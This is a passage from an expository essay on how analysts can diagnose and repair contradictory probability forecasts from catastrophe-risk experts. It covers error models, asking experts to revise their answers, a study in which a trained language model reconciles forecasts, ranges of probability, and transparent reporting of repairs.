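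Rounding is the easiest cause to rule out, because an analyst can calculate the largest gap it could produce. If AI Expert #9 rounded every step to the nearest five percentage points, the unrounded steps would multiply to at most 0.69%, still far below 15%.

Poor conditioning is easy to confuse with a missing route, since either can make the direct answer higher than the product. To tell them apart, the analyst can ask the expert how much of the direct answer comes from futures in which all the steps happen. If the expert says nearly all of it, the direct answer does contradict the product, and the analyst should check the later steps first. If the expert says hardly any, the numbers may need no repair.

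Some contradictions have no particular cause. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) reviews evidence that people give different probabilities for the same event on different occasions, even when they have learned nothing new. Their answers vary more near 50% than near 0% or 100%. An expert who gives an event 48% and its complement 57% may therefore have no reason for the mismatch. Asking both questions again a few weeks later would help to show whether it was noise. It probably was if the gap changes size or direction. An expert who repeats the same two numbers probably has a reason for each, or remembers them.

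### Modelling the expert's error

When the expert is unavailable, an analyst can model how the expert's answers might have gone wrong. Lindley and colleagues divide this into three judgements: how likely the analyst thinks the event is, how well the expert's real beliefs match the facts, and how far the expert's stated numbers differ from those beliefs. The third matters most for recovering what the expert believes, but an analyst who wants the best forecast of the event needs all three.

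For a scenario with steps, they treat the direct answer and the product of the step probabilities as two measurements of the same belief. In their example, a man gives himself a 35% chance of dying from cancer, a 40% chance of getting it, and a 70% chance of dying from it if he does. The last two multiply to 28%. If every answer has the same typical error in percentage points, the reconciled figure is 31%. It is closer to the product because each step's error shrinks when multiplied by the other step's probability.

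Extending this calculation to AI Expert #9's six steps gives 0.45%, almost the same result as ignoring the direct answer of 15%. An error of one percentage point in the sixth step changes the product by only 0.04 points, so the method treats the product as nearly 400 times as reliable as the direct answer. The earlier repair in log-odds gave 2.6%, so the choice of scale alone changes the answer almost sixfold, without anyone having considered what the forecaster meant.

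The expert can supply some of the missing information by giving limits for each answer, with wider limits where the error is likely to be larger. Suppose AI Expert #9 had said that the figure from the steps could be wrong by a factor of 2 and the direct answer by a factor of 10. A weighted average on a logarithmic scale would then put the whole scenario at 0.55%. Swapping the limits would put it at 11%. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted by Lindley and colleagues, observed that people resolve inconsistencies by giving up the opinions they are less sure of, though he complained that his own theory could not make "sure" and "unsure" less vague. Weighting the answers by their limits is one way to act on his observation.

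A second estimate also makes the result look more reliable, sometimes more reliable than it is. Lindley and colleagues imagine someone who directly estimates a 70% chance of a major energy crisis. The same person puts the chance at 50% if some other event happens and 80% if it does not. The other event has an even chance, so these two answers imply 65%, and the reconciled figure is 67%. If the errors in the three answers are independent, the reconciled figure has a third of the direct answer's variance. If the errors have correlations of 0.5, the reconciled figure is still 67% but has two-thirds of the direct answer's variance. A catastrophe expert usually bases every answer on the same picture of the world, so an analyst who assumes independence will overstate the precision of the result.

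The analyst's judgements about the expert may also be incoherent, and reconciling them would require further judgements. Lindley and colleagues reply that somebody has to assume coherence at some point to stop this regress. They also concede that nobody had yet shown that people could supply the necessary judgements for realistic problems.

### Returning the contradiction to the expert

Lindley and colleagues accept that analysts could often just ask experts to resolve their own inconsistencies. Experts know things about their answers that no error model contains, such as whether they misread a question. But how the analyst asks can influence the result.

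Thinking through the parts of a problem may not be enough. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024), 96 people forecast three decisions, such as whether Theresa May would call an election within 30 days. For each decision, they then estimated the lowest chance of success at which the decision-maker would act, estimated the actual chance of success, and forecast the decision again.

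The researchers counted a forecast as inconsistent if it gave the action more than a 50% chance when success was less likely than the decision-maker required, or less than a 50% chance when success was more likely than required. Of the 288 first forecasts, 86 were inconsistent. When people answered again, they corrected 12.8% of the inconsistent forecasts (about 11) and made 3.5% of the consistent ones inconsistent (about 7), which left 82. An inconsistent forecast doesn't necessarily break a law of probability, since May might have called an election on poor odds. Still, the result suggests that analysts need to point out the conflict because they can't rely on experts to notice it.

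Asking experts to reconsider every answer is also risky. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), a paper about language models, works out when changing answers to yes-or-no questions improves accuracy. If 90% of the first answers are right, wrong answers must change at more than nine times the rate of right ones, because there are nine times as many right answers. The same arithmetic explains the small gain in Gomez and colleagues' experiment. About 70% of the forecasts were consistent at first, so the inconsistent ones had to change at more than 2.3 times the rate of the others, and they changed at 3.7 times that rate. Although probabilities are not simply right or wrong, it still seems sensible to ask experts to reconsider only the answers that conflict.

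*(De)Noise* (2024) tested five ways of having people review their estimates of apartment prices. People changed their answers under all five, but became more accurate only when they reviewed carefully selected pairs of apartments or saw a machine's advice. This hints that showing an expert two conflicting answers together works better than a general request to check the form, though catastrophe risks, unlike apartment prices, have no known answers.

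An expert who sees that their probabilities conflict may still keep the first number, as most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament did. But those participants were resisting other people's arguments, and they may be more willing to correct their own contradictions. An analyst can reduce anchoring by asking the question again before showing the expert their old answer.

Experts may instead change their answers too readily. Telling AI Expert #9 that the steps imply 0.41% suggests that the analyst expects to hear 0.41%. Adopting that figure is also the easiest correction, because it changes one number and leaves six alone. The expert could do so without reconsidering anything, and the resulting coherence would be worthless as evidence. A better approach is to show the expert what the steps imply for the whole and what the whole implies for the steps, and to say that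 all the estimates may be left unchanged.

Asking for an explanation helps, although people can produce one easily. In an experiment in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025), all the participants readily explained inconsistencies between general rules and particular facts. Their explanations usually changed a rule and kept the facts, which altered their beliefs more than necessary. This is evidence against projection as a model of how people change their minds, because projection makes the smallest change. An expert who discovers a contradiction may want to rethink a whole scenario, which could change several answers a lot. Because explanations come so easily, an analyst should look for a specific one, such as a route the expert had counted or a safeguard they had forgotten. A vague explanation like "I was being too pessimistic" is less useful because it would fit any downward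 revision.

### A model that reads the reasons

Yuan and colleagues tested how much a forecaster's reasons help reconcile its forecasts. They argue that two related questions can bring different evidence to mind. For instance, a forecast of whether a candidate will win by at least 1% might rest on party politics, and a forecast of a win by at least 5% on the economy and the polls. Projection averages the two numbers, whereas someone who reads the reasons can apply all the evidence to both questions.

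The forecaster in their study was GPT-5.1, with access to news from before each question's release. It gave a probability, a short explanation, arguments on each side and the main uncertainties. The questions came from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and on datasets such as economic statistics and share prices. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions for each one, including its complement, broader and narrower versions, and sometimes the other outcomes in a partition. The resulting groups had about seven questions each. A model screened the groups, and the researchers checked 150 sets of related questions by hand and found no mistakes.

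They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read a whole group, with its forecasts and reasons, and give new probabilities. Training rewarded accuracy, consistency and closeness to the first forecasts about equally. The accuracy reward used only the original questions, all of which had resolved before March 2026. The test used 243 market questions and 1,344 dataset questions released between May and July 2026, with the two kinds weighted equally.

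The trained model improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. The table compares it with other methods. Negative numbers are improvements on GPT-5.1's first forecasts.

| Method | Brier score | Violations among complements and partitions | Violations among nested events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model with reasons | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained model without reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
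| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 without reasons, told to obey the rules | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 with reasons | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| Trained model with reasons, but no reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Trained model with reasons, but ten forecasts of one question in place of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |

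The reasons greatly improved accuracy but barely affected consistency. Without them, the trained model did about as well as projection. The untrained GPT-5.1 also did better when it saw the reasons, though it left most of the contradictions in place. Its instructions also differed between the versions with and without reasons, so the reasons may not explain all of its improvement.

Removing contradictions contributed much less than the main result suggests. The model was just as accurate without a reward for consistency, and almost as accurate when it saw no related questions. The differences between 8.9%, 9.3% and 9.7% could easily be chance. Most of the gain seems to have come from learning to turn written reasons into a better probability, which a model could do even if the forecasts never conflicted.

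The 2.8% gain from projection counts in favour of coherence because the theorem of Predd and colleagues did not guarantee it. The theorem guarantees a better total score over all the linked questions, but Yuan and colleagues scored only the original ones, where projection could have made the forecasts worse.

Averaging ten forecasts reduced the squared error among complements by 76% but among partitions by only 21%. Most of the conflict between complements was therefore probably noise, while the partitions had a bias that averaging could not remove.

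An analyst would have trouble copying this method for catastrophe forecasts, because the model learned which reasons deserved weight from questions with known outcomes, and human extinction has none. Training it on an expert's short-run forecasts would mean assuming that the same habits of reasoning succeed or fail on short-run and catastrophe questions. The study also didn't test a chain of steps, so it offers no direct guidance on a conflict like AI Expert #9's. All the reasons came from GPT-5.1, but human experts may write less than they know, or write a justification after choosing a number.

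The method also aims for an accurate forecast rather than a record of the expert's beliefs. A model that reads the expert's reasons and gives a more accurate probability is making its own forecast, using the expert as a source. Lindley and colleagues describe an analyst with the same aim, who wants the best estimate of the event. That may be what a government needs, but nobody should publish the result as the expert's opinion. The results from the untrained models suggest a more modest use, in which a model reads the reasons, finds where two answers rest on different assumptions, and drafts a question for the expert.

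### Ranges for experts who can't decide

Some experts will understand the contradiction and still not know which number to change. Forcing them to choose would make them look more certain than they are. Lindley and colleagues mention reporting a range instead when someone gives an event 62% and its complement 34%. The second answer implies 66% for the event, so the analyst could report a probability between 62% and 66%.

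Lower and upper probabilities make this idea precise. A lower probability of 2% means the expert would pay up to 2 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. An upper probability of 10% means they would sell the ticket for 10 cents or more. They would neither buy nor sell at prices in between. With an ordinary probability, the two prices are the same.

On this reading, some answers that seem contradictory are consistent. The forecaster who gave catastrophe 0.1% and survival 95% may have meant "at least 0.1%" and "at least 95%". The chance of catastrophe is then between 0.1% and 5%, and the missing 4.9 points reflect the forecaster's indecision. Lower probabilities for an event and its complement can sum to less than 100% but not more.

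An expert's range for an event can also narrow the range for its complement. Suppose an expert puts catastrophe between 0.1% and 1%, and survival between 95% and 99.5%. The survival range implies a 0.5% to 5% chance of catastrophe, so only 0.5% to 1% fits both answers. If the two ranges for catastrophe did not overlap, the expert's answers would contradict each other in a way that imprecision could not explain.

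Ranges can also be incoherent, because they have rules too. *How to assess coherent beliefs* (2021) gives an example using belief functions, a kind of lower probability, in which "A and B" gets 1/2 but A gets only 1/4. This is impossible for both lower and ordinary probabilities. The paper corrects such assignments by projection, so an analyst who adopts ranges may still have to choose a repair.

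Long scenarios make ranges very wide. If an expert gives each of six steps a range whose top is twice its bottom, and the true values could all be at the top or all at the bottom, the top of the range for the whole scenario is 64 times the bottom. This may be an honest description of what the expert knows, but it is hard to act on. A government that will pay for a safeguard only if the risk exceeds 1% cannot decide from a range of 0.41% to 15% alone. Using the top of the range gives priority to whichever hazard people understand least, and rewards experts for being vague. Using the midpoint brings back the problem of choosing a scale, since it is 7.7% on an ordinary scale and 2.5% on a logarithmic one. A very wide range is also almost impossible to prove wrong.

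The government does not always need a single number, however. Both of AI Expert #9's answers are high enough to justify buying the safeguard if it is worth buying at any risk above 0.2%, and neither is if the threshold is 20%. An analyst with limited time should first investigate the contradictions that could change a decision.

The analyst should rule out causes other than indecision before reporting a range. If AI Expert #9's two numbers described different events, "between 0.41% and 15%" would wrongly suggest that the expert was undecided.

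### Reporting a repair

A published forecast should let readers undo the repair. For every question, the analyst can list the original answer, the repaired answer, the size of the change, the rule or reason for it, and whether the expert agreed. The table lists these for the invented expert who answered the questions about a human-caused pandemic. Suppose the analyst returned the conflicting answers to the expert, who explained them as shown.

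| Question | Original | Repaired | Change | Reason or rule | Expert agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-caused pandemic | 2% | 1% | Halved | Expert had counted deaths more than three years after the first case | Yes |
| Outbreak; emergency if there is an outbreak | 30%; 20% | 30%; 20% | None | – | – |
| Pandemic if there is an emergency | 10% | 16.7% | Up by two-thirds | Expert had pictured past natural emergencies and thinks a released pathogen could be worse | Yes |
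| No human-caused pandemic | 99% | 99% | None | – | – |
| Partition | 70%, 24%, 5%, 1% | 70%, 24%, 5%, 1% | None | – | – |
| Pandemic of any origin | 1.5% | 1.5% | None | – | – |
| Human-caused pandemic with and without screening laws | 1%; 2% | 0.59%; 1.18% | Both divided by 1.7 | Analyst rescaled them to match the 1%, with the chance of the laws still at 30% | Yes, but unsure of the exact figures |

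The expert's reasons were enough to decide the first two corrections, and only the last row needed a mathematical repair. Dividing both answers by the same number preserves the expert's view that the laws would halve the risk. Least squares would have given 0.64% and 1.16%, which also match the total but imply that the laws reduce the risk by less than half. Stating the rule lets readers notice this difference and choose another rule.

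For small probabilities, the report should give each change as a ratio as well as in percentage points. Lowering a risk from 2% to 1% halves the expected number of deaths, though a change of one point looks trivial.

An expert's agreement to a repair is more convincing if they can explain the new number and if they give a similar one some weeks later without seeing their earlier answer. Experts who reject a repair should be able to have both original answers published with a note that the answers conflict. For AI Expert #9, that would mean publishing 15% and 0.41% with the forecaster's explanation and without a compromise figure.

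When a panel's average includes repaired answers, the analyst should also publish the average of the original answers and say how many experts accepted their repairs. If the average risk is 1% before repair and 3% after, readers need to know whether the experts changed their minds or the analyst's formula tripled the estimate.
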